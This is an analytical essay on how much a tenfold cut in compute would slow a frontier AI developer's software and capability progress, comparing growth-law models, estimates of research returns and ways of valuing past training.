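If an algorithm saves more compute in larger runs, a developer that has to shrink its runs also loses part of that saving. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, saves a factor of 1.1 in runs of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 in runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the saving grows by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, that factor is about 1.3.

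Suppose a tenfold cut shrinks the developer's largest run from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP. In units of the older algorithm's compute,

before the cut: 10²⁵ × 4 = 4 × 10²⁵

after the cut: 10²⁴ × 3.1 = 3.1 × 10²⁴.

Effective compute has fallen by a factor of 13. The same calculation gives a larger drop with the figures from Gundlach and colleagues. Their total gain rises from 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or by a factor of 2.3 for each tenfold increase in compute. A run with a tenth of the compute would therefore have 23 times less effective compute, measured in LSTM compute.

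No developer would go back to LSTMs after a compute cut, though, and the performance of a Transformer trained with a tenth of the compute doesn't depend on how well an LSTM would have done. The figure of 23 shows why it can be misleading to multiply a small run's compute by an efficiency gain measured in a large run.

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but no new algorithms. Software efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, purely because the runs get bigger, but it does not grow when measured against ordinary Transformers. Any part of the estimated progress that comes from this effect would stop as soon as compute stopped growing. Dividing out 63% annual growth from a tenfold annual gain would leave a gain of about sixfold.

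Both timelines lose that part of the growth if the baseline is frozen, but only the developer under the cut loses it if the baseline is growing, which makes the slowdown larger. The lower level of compute matters in either case, because innovations found after the cut would be used in smaller training runs, where they may save less. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers may fail to recognise such innovations if they can only test them at small scale.

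Davidson thinks the distortion is small in the figures that AI companies use. A company probably compares this year's algorithms with last year's, and its training runs grow only a few-fold over that year. In another made-up example, a company measures a gain of about 3.3 times when its new model also uses three times the compute of the old one. It would have measured 2.5 times if it had tested the new algorithms at the old scale. This argument is good for the companies' own measurements, which they do not publish, but it is weaker for estimates that go back to 2012, since those include the switch to Transformers.

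### Faster progress in 2026

Most of the estimates above also predate an acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on its Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

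Progress at Anthropic has since sped up again. Staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent eleven weeks at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

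The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration by doing part of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the earlier estimate was about 1.7 and rose to 1.9 when recent internal models were added. From public models alone, one could still argue that scores jumped once and the trend otherwise stayed the same.

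If the overall pace of capability progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, the pace of software progress has to more than double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it would rise to perhaps 2.5 to 3 times its old level. The running example gives a similar result. Effective compute there grows 40-fold a year, so doubling the pace means growth of 1,600-fold (40 × 40). Training compute still contributes a factor of 4, so software has to improve 400-fold a year instead of 10-fold, which is about 2.6 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

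A growth rate of 400 times a year seems implausibly high, and it depends on the assumed earlier growth rate and acceleration. The same calculation gives 36 times a year if software was growing 3 times a year before the acceleration, or 44 if it was growing 10 times a year and the all-developer acceleration of 1.4 is used. These figures also assume that each extra point on the index takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, which nobody has shown for scores this high. Still, if METR is roughly right, 10 times a year is more likely to be too low than too high for a leading developer in late 2026.

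OpenAI's data also show an acceleration, but they are harder to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The blogger gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a good deal of unused compute within a few months. If so, much of the change comes from a delayed increase in T and a backlog of older ideas, and the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare compute.

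### Why the rate dominates the uncertainty

The evidence suggests that training compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 to 5 a year, or 1.3 to 2.3 doublings. Epoch AI's 80% interval for software progress is a factor of 2 to 50 a year, or 1 to 5.6 doublings, which doesn't account for the acceleration in 2026. The table shows what this means if training compute grows by a factor of 4 a year.

| Software growth per year | Growth in effective compute | Software's share of progress (log scale) | Compute needed to match a year-old run |
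|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 33% | 1/2 |
| 3 | 12 times | 44% | 1/3 |
| 10 | 40 times | 62% | 1/10 |
| 50 | 200 times | 74% | 1/50 |

The last two columns have opposite effects on the slowdown factor. When software supplies most of the progress, a developer can keep more of its pace on a tenth of the compute, because the cut reduces training directly but research only in part. But fast software progress also makes old training obsolete sooner. If a developer can match last year's run with a fiftieth of the compute, its stock of past training does less to soften the cut in the first year or two.

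The measured rate also affects the estimate of how quickly further gains get harder. Davidson describes a common method, which is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. This gives roughly the inverse of the difficulty exponent β. For the same growth in research inputs, an efficiency gain of 10 times a year gives a ratio about twice as high as a gain of 3 times a year, and so a β about half as large.

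## How far algorithmic research slows with less compute

Most models of AI progress use a rule that economists developed for research in general. For software efficiency it is

S′/S = R × S^(−β).

S′ is the speed at which software efficiency rises, so S′/S is its proportional growth rate. R is research effort, the combined output of researchers and their experiments. The last term stands for difficulty. Researchers make the easy improvements first, so the same effort brings slower growth as S rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicate text from training data, a gain that a developer can make only once. The difficulty exponent β sets how much growth slows. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that the same effort brings. In the running example β is 1.7, so each doubling cuts the growth rate by more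 than two thirds.

Experiment compute enters the rule through research effort, R. If staff and everything else stay the same, R is proportional to experiment compute raised to the power α, so cutting experiment compute by a factor of k divides R by k^α. With k = 10 and α = 0.4, R falls by a factor of about 2.5.

If R then stays constant, the time it takes to raise software efficiency from S₁ to S₂ is

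(S₂^β − S₁^β) / (β × R).

Dividing the time with the cut by the time without it gives k^α, so research takes 2.5 times as long to reach any given level of software efficiency, whatever β is. The gap in efficiency on a given date is smaller, because the slower developer still has easier ideas left to find. Suppose S starts at 1 and is growing at the running example's rate on the day of the cut. After a year with β = 1.7, S would be 2.5 without the cut and 1.7 with it. With β = 0.5, S would be 4.6 without the cut and 2.1 with it.

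### How much research a unit of compute buys

The value α = 0.4 comes from the AI Futures Project, which interviewed and polled people who work on AI and concluded that 10 times the experiment compute would give about 2.5 times the research effort. The exponent is the base-10 logarithm of 2.5, which is 0.40.

An α well below 1 is plausible, because a team with less compute can drop its least promising experiments, run others at a smaller scale and stop failing ones earlier. But it is hard to say how much this helps, and other estimates of α differ. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) reports that, for the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, researchers said they would make 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute. Read literally, that means 60% of the original speed, which gives an α of only 0.22. If the researchers meant 40%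 of the original speed, α is again 0.40.

Davidson and Houlden also have their own model, in which labour and compute contribute equally to research and a penalty exponent of 0.6 accounts for duplicated work. Their main equation applies the penalty to both inputs, which makes the exponent on compute 0.3. In a side calculation they apply it only to labour, so the exponent on compute is 0.5. Their papers use α for the exponent on labour, which is different from the α used here.

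| Basis | α | Research slowdown from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 interviews, read literally | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Davidson and Houlden, penalty on both inputs | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| AI Futures Project's interviews and poll | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden, penalty on labour only | 0.5 | 3.2 |

All of these are judgements about a hypothetical situation, and nobody has measured α at a frontier company.

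### How quickly further gains get harder

β is even harder to pin down. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the growth law with a measured input I, such as the number of researchers, so that R = θ × I^λ. Here θ is a constant and λ is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The data seldom reveal λ and β separately. They say more about the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research: if inputs and efficiency both grow steadily, r is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of inputs.

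Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers have improved continually since 2013, and at about 1.4 for computer vision. They warn that counting researchers leaves out the growth in experiment compute, which also drives software progress. They also found that adding a measure of research input often did not significantly improve the fit to the data, so it can be hard to confirm statistically even that more research brought faster progress.

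Davidson and Houlden adjust the computer-vision figure for a future in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Step | Returns r |
|---|---|
| Computer-vision training | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to invent algorithms for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
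| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The factor of 9/16 comes from two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held capability fixed, found 16 months. Most of the other steps are informed guesses, and the adjustments are large relative to the starting figure.

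Converting this r into β takes two steps. First, r in their model covers only labour, whose exponent is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 at their median values, so β = 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. Second, they measure software by how much useful work AI can do on a given amount of compute, and count one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. Difficulty therefore rises twice as fast per doubling of S as per doubling of their measure, so β in the notation used here is about 0.5, with a range of about 0.2 to 1.5.

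*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses λ = 0.4 and returns of 1.25, which gives β = 0.32. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 in October 2026, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. That estimate doesn't separate λ from β, but if λ is 0.6, it implies a β of about 0.6, with an interval of 0.2 to 1.3.

The running example's β of 1.7 is higher than all of these and fits poorly with past progress. For S to grow tenfold a year with β = 1.7, research effort would have to grow 50-fold a year (10^1.7). Fourfold growth in experiment compute raises effort only 1.7-fold (4^0.4). If more staff and better AI assistance doubled that factor, effort would grow about 3.5-fold, and β would have to be about 0.5 to match S's observed growth. A β of 1.7 therefore makes most sense as a pessimistic assumption about the improvements that remain.

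*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that part of the gain credited to software may have come from larger training runs. If so, returns to research are lower than they look and β is higher. The value of β affects the overall slowdown even though it drops out of the time needed to reach a given S. A developer short of training compute can reach the same capability with better software, and a lower β makes that software easier to find, which reduces the slowdown.

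### Innovations that took little compute

Another approach is to look at how much compute researchers used for past discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP of the experiments described in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

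Many of the 36 innovations took very little compute to develop. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all its models, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would do the same arithmetic in a little over a day. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of FLOP because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations, which could be checked without training a whole model. Some of those nine, such as ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, still required a lot of hardware for a short time.

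Barnett also found that a cap at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. So would a cap of eight H100s, which is half the size of the largest cluster that could operate unmonitored under MIRI's draft treaty. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need other measures too.

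But the compute needed per innovation has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed negligible FLOP. If the trend continued to 2028, the median requirements would be about 10²⁴ FLOP of compute and about 1,000 H100s of hardware. A frontier developer would still have far more than that after a tenfold cut.

This makes the study less informative about a cut in total compute than it first appears. A cap on the size of a single experiment limits which ideas a researcher can test. After a tenfold cut in total compute, a large company could still run almost any one of these experiments, but far fewer of them. For instance, if the cut left it with 10²⁶ FLOP a year for experiments, it could run a hundred tests of 10²⁴ FLOP instead of a thousand. How much progress it would lose depends on how many tests it takes to find something useful, which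 is hard to estimate because published papers rarely include the failures.

### Counting discoveries and valuing them

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Barnett. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab divided innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help only in large runs, then tested several on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that help at any scale (layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention) together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The Transformer, by contrast, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 in large runs. Josephson estimates that innovations that help only in large runs account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, and expects hardware restrictions to slow progress by making such innovations harder to find and confirm.

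A simple count of innovations doesn't show how much each one contributed. In Barnett's catalogue of 36, the Transformer and a small change to a normalisation step each count as one innovation. Half the innovations could therefore account for much more or much less than half the progress. Gundlach and colleagues found, for example, that two changes supplied most of the gain up to 2023.

But weighting innovations by value does not necessarily make compute more important. The Transformer is the most valuable innovation on the list, and it took among the least compute to test. Its inventors needed eight chips to see that it worked, years before anyone trained a model large enough to get the full benefit. Josephson has strong evidence about where the gains appear but weaker evidence about how much compute it takes to discover them. The 99% figure also depends on how one adds up the multipliers.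 On the logarithmic scale that the growth law uses, a 3.5-fold gain alongside a 50-fold one still makes up about a quarter of the total.

Still, some evidence supports Gundlach and colleagues' worry that small tests can miss good ideas. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, brought little benefit when researchers introduced it in 2019 because their models were small. One of the researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned text predictors into chatbots, might not improve GPT-2 at all, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

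### The full cost of a discovery

The experiments in a paper also use only part of the compute that a discovery takes. Barnett notes that counting only these experiments leaves out abandoned attempts, the earlier research that an idea builds on, and the follow-up work showing that it still helps in a large model. The study excludes post-training and everything that companies keep secret. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to save it, so they might have been able to make the same discoveries with less.

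Companies' spending suggests that the omissions are large. Denain and Wu estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to work other than the final training of released models. Even allowing for synthetic data and unreleased models, OpenAI is unlikely to have spent so much if a few days on eight chips were enough to find and confirm a typical improvement. The spending shows that OpenAI expected more experiments to be worth paying for, which is evidence against an α near zero. But α could still be well below 1, since even a modest speed-up could be worth billions to a company racing its competitors.

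Developers with less compute offer a rough natural test of how much algorithmic research depends on it. DeepSeek trained V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, while Meta used 30.8 million on the more powerful H100 for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's researchers still developed important algorithms with much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute last year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) together. If research slowed in proportion to compute, companies like these should fall further behind every year, but on some benchmarks they have stayed close. However, they are catching up with help from the leaders, and they would lose much of that help if a cut applied to everyone, so their record probably makes compute look less important than it is.

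### People, AI researchers and experiments

Research depends on labour as well as compute. Human researchers keep working after a cut, with fewer experiments to run and more time to think about each one. AI researchers, however, run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) represents their labour as the compute that runs them multiplied by a term for the quality of the model. A tenfold cut leaves a tenth as many AI researchers, but they are as good as before because the company keeps its best model.

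A cut in compute slows research more as AI takes over the work. In Davidson and Houlden's main equation, a tenfold cut in experiment compute alone slows research by a factor of 2.0. If AI does all the research, the same cut also removes nine tenths of the labour. Compute and labour each have an exponent of 0.3, so research slows by a factor of 10^0.6, or 4.0.

That calculation assumes that each extra AI researcher still contributes when there are few chips for experiments. The five AI company researchers whom Forethought interviewed in March 2024 had doubts. Forethought asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which is 900 times the labour. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, which corresponds to an exponent on labour between 0.1 and 0.44. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and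 one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), automated coding likewise matters less and less as experiments become the constraint. Better research taste, meaning skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, helps more because it gets more out of each experiment. Improving it is a second way for AI to raise R after a cut without more chips. The group notes that a company with abundant AI labour could also move to research that needs less compute, which its model leaves out.

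Tadepalli's model treats compute only as a way to run AI researchers and excludes the compute they need for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* instead treats experiment compute as the only input. The value of α depends on where the truth lies between these two assumptions.

### Why α may change over a tenfold cut

A single exponent implies that every halving of compute slows research by the same proportion. That is reasonable for small changes but may be wrong for a tenfold cut, which is more than three halvings. If compute and labour complement each other, each further halving slows research by a larger proportion, because researchers who can already run too few experiments can then run even fewer.

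In the AI Futures Project's model this effect is mild. The model combines labour with experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and treats the two as slight complements. If it is set so that 10 times the compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, a tenth of the compute divides effort by about 2.7. Automation makes a larger difference, because as labour becomes abundant, α approaches 0.65 and a tenfold cut in compute slows research by a factor of 4.5.

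The data are too weak to show how well compute and labour can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if neither input can replace the other and above 1 if they replace each other easily. Their estimate was 2.6 when they used raw compute as the input, but about zero when they used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models.

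Both results come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, which makes the second result especially fragile.

Even so, their second model raises a problem for any estimate of α. Suppose the number of near-frontier experiments limits research. If new ideas have to work at the size of the training runs from before the cut, a tenfold cut leaves a tenth as many useful experiments, and research could slow by almost a factor of 10. If the developer's training runs also shrink tenfold, its experiments can shrink with them, so it can run as many as before, and research on algorithms for those smaller runs need not slow at all. In either case, researchers who could reliably predict the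 results of large runs from small ones would avoid much of the problem.

The researchers' estimates are most plausible for a team that has had time to redesign its experiments and choose questions that need less compute. In the first months after a sudden cut, a company would have half-finished large experiments and staff whose skills and tools suit the old compute budget. Research would probably slow by a factor of more than 2.5 at first, then partly recover.

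## Two simple calculations that give a low and a high bound

A tenfold cut slows research and also leaves less compute for training. The usual way to combine the two effects is to multiply cumulative training compute by software efficiency:

E = C × S.

This formula does not include yearly training compute, T. A cut changes T, so to use the formula, one has to decide what the cut does to C. The two obvious choices are to keep C as it is and let it grow more slowly from there, or to divide it by 10. With the running example's values, the first gives a slowdown of 2.5 and the second gives 126.

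### The models behind the formula

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. If effective compute grew about threefold a year, that increase would take about eight years. Davidson then accounted for AI helping with its own development and sampled the uncertain inputs, which brought the median estimate down to about three years.

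In Davidson's version, effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by the dollars spent on the largest training run. It therefore counts only the physical compute used in that run, rather than the total used in all past training.

Epoch AI built GATE to study how automation by AI could affect output, consumption and investment. It describes the results as forecasts conditional on the assumptions a user chooses, not as its own predictions. GATE multiplies software efficiency by the stock of working chips, which makes sense because a chip bought last year can run this year's algorithms. However, its largest training run grows by the effective compute the developer adds at each moment, so later algorithms do not increase the value of earlier training. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes both GATE and Davidson's model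 as multiplying software efficiency by training compute, which is only partly right for GATE.

The original AI Futures Model was built to forecast when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. It multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model's developers set the effective compute needed to fully automate coding using METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also treats task length as a function of training compute times software efficiency.

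The product overstates the value of old training because it counts every past FLOP at today's efficiency. When compute and software both grow steadily, the mix of old and new training in C stays the same, so the product is too high by the same proportion every year and its growth rate is still correct. After a sudden cut, the developer adds little new training while the old training ages, so the overstatement grows and distorts the growth rate.

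### Keeping the stock

Under the low reading, C stays at its current level but grows at a tenth of the old rate. The effect on growth in E is easier to calculate with the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors, because the logarithms add where the factors multiply. Before the cut, training compute contributes ln 4 = 1.39 a year and software contributes ln 10 = 2.30, for a total of 3.69.

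The contribution from training falls from 1.39 to 0.14 on the day of the cut, because the developer adds a tenth as much compute to the same stock. The effect on software depends on whether research slows too.

| On the day of the cut | From training | From software | Growth in E | Yearly factor | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1.39 | 2.30 | 3.69 | 40 | 1 |
| Tenfold cut, software unaffected | 0.14 | 2.30 | 2.44 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
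| Tenfold cut, research 2.5 times slower | 0.14 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The middle row fits a rule that limits final training runs but not experiments. Under such a rule, a developer that lost 90% of its training compute would still progress at two thirds of its old pace. If the cut also applied to experiments, the developer would progress at a little over a quarter of its old pace.

Both figures overstate how well the developer with the cut does, because they apply later software improvements to its old training runs. A year after the cut, 88% of the developer's compute stock still dates from before it. If software efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.7 in the meantime, E = C × S multiplies the whole stock by 1.7, including runs that finished before the new algorithms existed.

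A developer benefits from a better training algorithm only by training a model with it. It would need more than seven years to repeat all of its past training at a tenth of the old rate. It would not have to repeat all of it, because better algorithms need fewer FLOP for the same result and it could improve an existing model instead of starting again. But it would still need some of the compute that the cut has made scarce.

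### Dividing the stock by ten

To get the high bound, we divide both C and T by 10. Effective compute then drops tenfold on the day of the cut. In the running example, it had been growing 40-fold a year, so the drop is equivalent to losing the last seven and a half months of progress.

Dividing by 10 is the right calculation for chips. If a government switched off nine tenths of a company's chips, the company could do only a tenth as much computation. But C measures training already done, and the company still has the models that training produced. It can keep using its best model, train it further and have it help with research. For the high reading to be literally true, the company would have to delete its models and replace them with ones trained on a tenth of the total compute.

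Davidson's version of the formula makes this mistake easy, because its physical compute term is the largest training run at a given time. Entering a tenth of the budget gives a tenth of the effective compute. That fairly describes a new model trained from scratch on the smaller budget, but the company would have no reason to use that model while it still had a better one.

A company could also offset part of a one-time loss by running its models longer on each question. In GATE, 10 to 100 times as much computation per question can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. But this would be expensive, and such techniques can rarely make up for more than a few factors of 10. They could offset a single tenfold drop in capability but would not restore the old rate of growth.

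### Comparing the same capability

The growth rates in the table above apply only to the day of the cut, but N depends on the growth rate at every capability level along the way. If C stays fixed after the cut, each reading gives a simple formula for N. These formulas combine E = C × S with the growth law for software, and do not come from any of the models above.

With C fixed, effective compute grows only as fast as software efficiency. Without the cut, that rate is

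R × S^(−β).

Under the low reading, C is the same with and without the cut, so a developer needs the same S to reach a given capability in both cases. The cut divides research effort by k^α, so reaching any given S takes k^α times as long, whatever β is:

N = k^α = 10^0.4 = 2.5.

Under the high reading, the developer with the cut has only C/k. To reach the same effective compute as before, it needs k times as much software efficiency, or k × S. Its growth rate at that capability is therefore

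(R / k^α) × (k × S)^(−β) = R × S^(−β) / k^(α+β),

which gives

N = k^(α+β).

With β = 1, this is 10^1.4, or about 25. With the running example's β of 1.7, it is 10^2.1, or about 126. The developer has a smaller research effort and much harder problems to solve, since it must find ten times more software efficiency than a developer whose compute wasn't cut to reach the same level.

The table applies both formulas to a doubling of effective compute. In the high-bound calculation, the time this doubling takes is measured from when the developer regains the capability it had before the cut.

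| β | Without the cut | Low reading | High reading | N, low | N, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 years | 0.9 years | 2.9 years | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 0.43 years | 1.1 years | 10.9 years | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1.7 | 0.57 years | 1.4 years | 72 years | 2.5 | 126 |

Regaining the old capability alone would take almost 5 years with β = 0.5, about 10 with β = 1 and over 31 with β = 1.7. It is hard to believe that a company would need three decades to recover seven and a half months of progress, especially since it would still have the old model.

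The high bound is so high mainly because it uses a β of 1.7. The evidence on past software progress fits a β of about 0.5 better, which would bring the high bound below a tenfold slowdown. The low bound depends only on α, and the estimates of α discussed earlier, from 0.22 to 0.5, put it between a 1.7-fold and a 3.2-fold slowdown.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, uses a formula of the same form as the low bound. At any given capability, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so a tenfold cut in compute makes progress 3.2 times slower. The formula has no separate term for accumulated training. In the paper's main scenario, compute also keeps doubling every six months, and it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every scientific field. A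 single tenfold cut at the start, followed by the same growth, would stretch the 18 months to about 33. That is only 1.8 times as long, because growing compute gradually makes up for the cut.

The high bound rises further if smaller training runs benefit less from modern algorithms. In Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, a tenfold cut reduced effective compute by a factor of 13, and making up that loss with software would raise the bound for β = 1 from 25 to about 33.

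### When training compute keeps accumulating

Both formulas assume that C stops growing after the cut. In practice, both developers would keep training, and with a frozen baseline they would add T₀ and T₀/10 a year to their stocks, respectively.

This raises the low estimate, because the developer without the cut now gets ahead through training as well as research. In the running example, that developer needs 1.6 years to increase its effective compute tenfold, and its stock of training compute more than triples in that time. Under the low reading, the developer with the cut needs 8.2 years, and its stock only doubles. N is therefore 5.3 instead of 2.5.

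The high estimate falls much further. A developer whose stock has shrunk to a tenth starts with 0.072 years of T₀ and adds 0.1 years of T₀ every year, so its stock more than doubles in the first year. It regains its old capability after 2.3 years instead of 31, and takes another 9.6 years to reach ten times that level. Over the whole period it needs a sixfold improvement in software, rather than the hundredfold improvement it would have needed with C fixed at a tenth.

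| N for a tenfold increase in E | C fixed, low | C fixed, high | C growing, low | C growing, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| β = 1 | 2.5 | 25 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| β = 1.7 | 2.5 | 126 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

Most of the gap between 2.5 and 126 therefore comes from the assumption that training stops. If C grows instead, the two readings differ by less than 20% for a tenfold increase in capability, and β matters more than the choice between them. The difference is even smaller if the second milestone is further away. In the running example, both readings approach a slowdown of about 6, because training done after the cut eventually makes up most of the stock, whether or not the earlier part is divided by 10.

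These results leave out the time the developer spends regaining its old capability under the high reading. A government would probably include that time by counting from the day of the cut. For a tenfold increase in effective compute, the slowdown is then 7.6 under the high reading and 5.3 under the low reading. For a doubling, which takes three months without the cut, the slowdown is about 16 under the high reading and about 4 under the low reading. The treatment of old training therefore matters most in the first few years after a cut, when nearly all of a developer's training still dates from before it.

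## Counting each year's training at the algorithms of its time

To avoid crediting old training with new algorithms, a formula has to keep track of when each FLOP went into a model. The simplest way is to multiply each year's training by the software efficiency of that year, and add the result to what the developer already has:

E′ = T × S.

E′ is the rate at which effective compute rises, and S′ is the rate at which software efficiency rises. Each FLOP counts at the software efficiency of the day the developer uses it, and it keeps that value afterwards. If S doubles next year, each FLOP of next year's training will count twice as much, but the value of last year's training won't change.

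Economists make a similar distinction for machinery. A better way of scheduling shifts can help every existing factory immediately, but a car maker benefits from a faster microchip only after buying computers that contain it. In the formula, a better training algorithm is like the microchip, because developers benefit from it only when they use compute to train a model with it.

The AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasting model on this principle in 2026. The model now simulates the training run of the leading AI system, so software improvements take effect only as the developer trains with them. The group first needed this change for its work on Plan A, and it can also now use the model to estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute.

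The change led the group to forecast a somewhat slower takeoff (the period of rapid progress after AI automates coding). Suppose software growth jumped tenfold in the running example, from 2.3 to 23 a year on the logarithmic scale, while training compute stayed flat. The growth rate of effective compute would rise by the full amount immediately with E = C × S, but would take about five weeks to reach two thirds of the new rate with E′ = T × S. This short delay rules out some of the fastest takeoffs.

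The formula treats all of a developer's training as one continuous run, in which every new FLOP improves the same model. In practice, developers sometimes start from scratch, which is a bigger setback when compute is scarce.

### How much past training is worth

If T × S has grown at a steady rate h for a long time, adding up all past training gives

E₀ = T₀ × S₀ / h.

This is the same sum as for cumulative compute, except that old FLOP now count for less. In the running example, T × S grows 40-fold a year, so h is ln 40, or 3.69. The developer's effective compute on the day of the cut therefore equals 0.27 years (a little over three months) of training at the current rate with current algorithms. Its cumulative compute equals almost nine months of training at the current rate.

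For a developer that trains with 10²⁷ FLOP a year, and with S₀ set to 1, effective compute is 2.7 × 10²⁶, but C × S gives 7.2 × 10²⁶, which is 2.7 times the correct value. A FLOP from a year ago counts a tenth as much as one used today, and one from two years ago counts a hundredth, so the last 12 months of training supply 97.5% of the effective compute but only 75% of the raw FLOP.

Past training therefore gives a developer less protection from a cut than its raw size suggests. With a tenth of its old training budget and no new algorithms, the developer would need 7.2 years to double C but only 2.7 years to double E. Without the cut, it would have doubled E in about three months.

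### How growth falls and recovers

From here on, g is the growth rate of effective compute, not of training compute as in the earlier formula C₀ = T₀/g. It is the yearly addition divided by the existing total:

g = E′/E = T × S / E.

A tenfold cut divides T by 10 and leaves S and E unchanged, so g falls tenfold on the day of the cut, from 3.69 to 0.37 in the running example. This first drop doesn't depend on α or β, because research has had no time to fall behind.

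What happens next depends on how fast the top and bottom of that fraction change. The top, T × S, grows at rate h. The bottom, E, grows at rate g. The proportional growth rate of a fraction is the difference between the two, so g′/g = h − g, or

g′ = g × (h − g).

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it reaches a limit. When g is below h, the value of each year's training grows faster than the total, so g rises. When g is above h, g falls.

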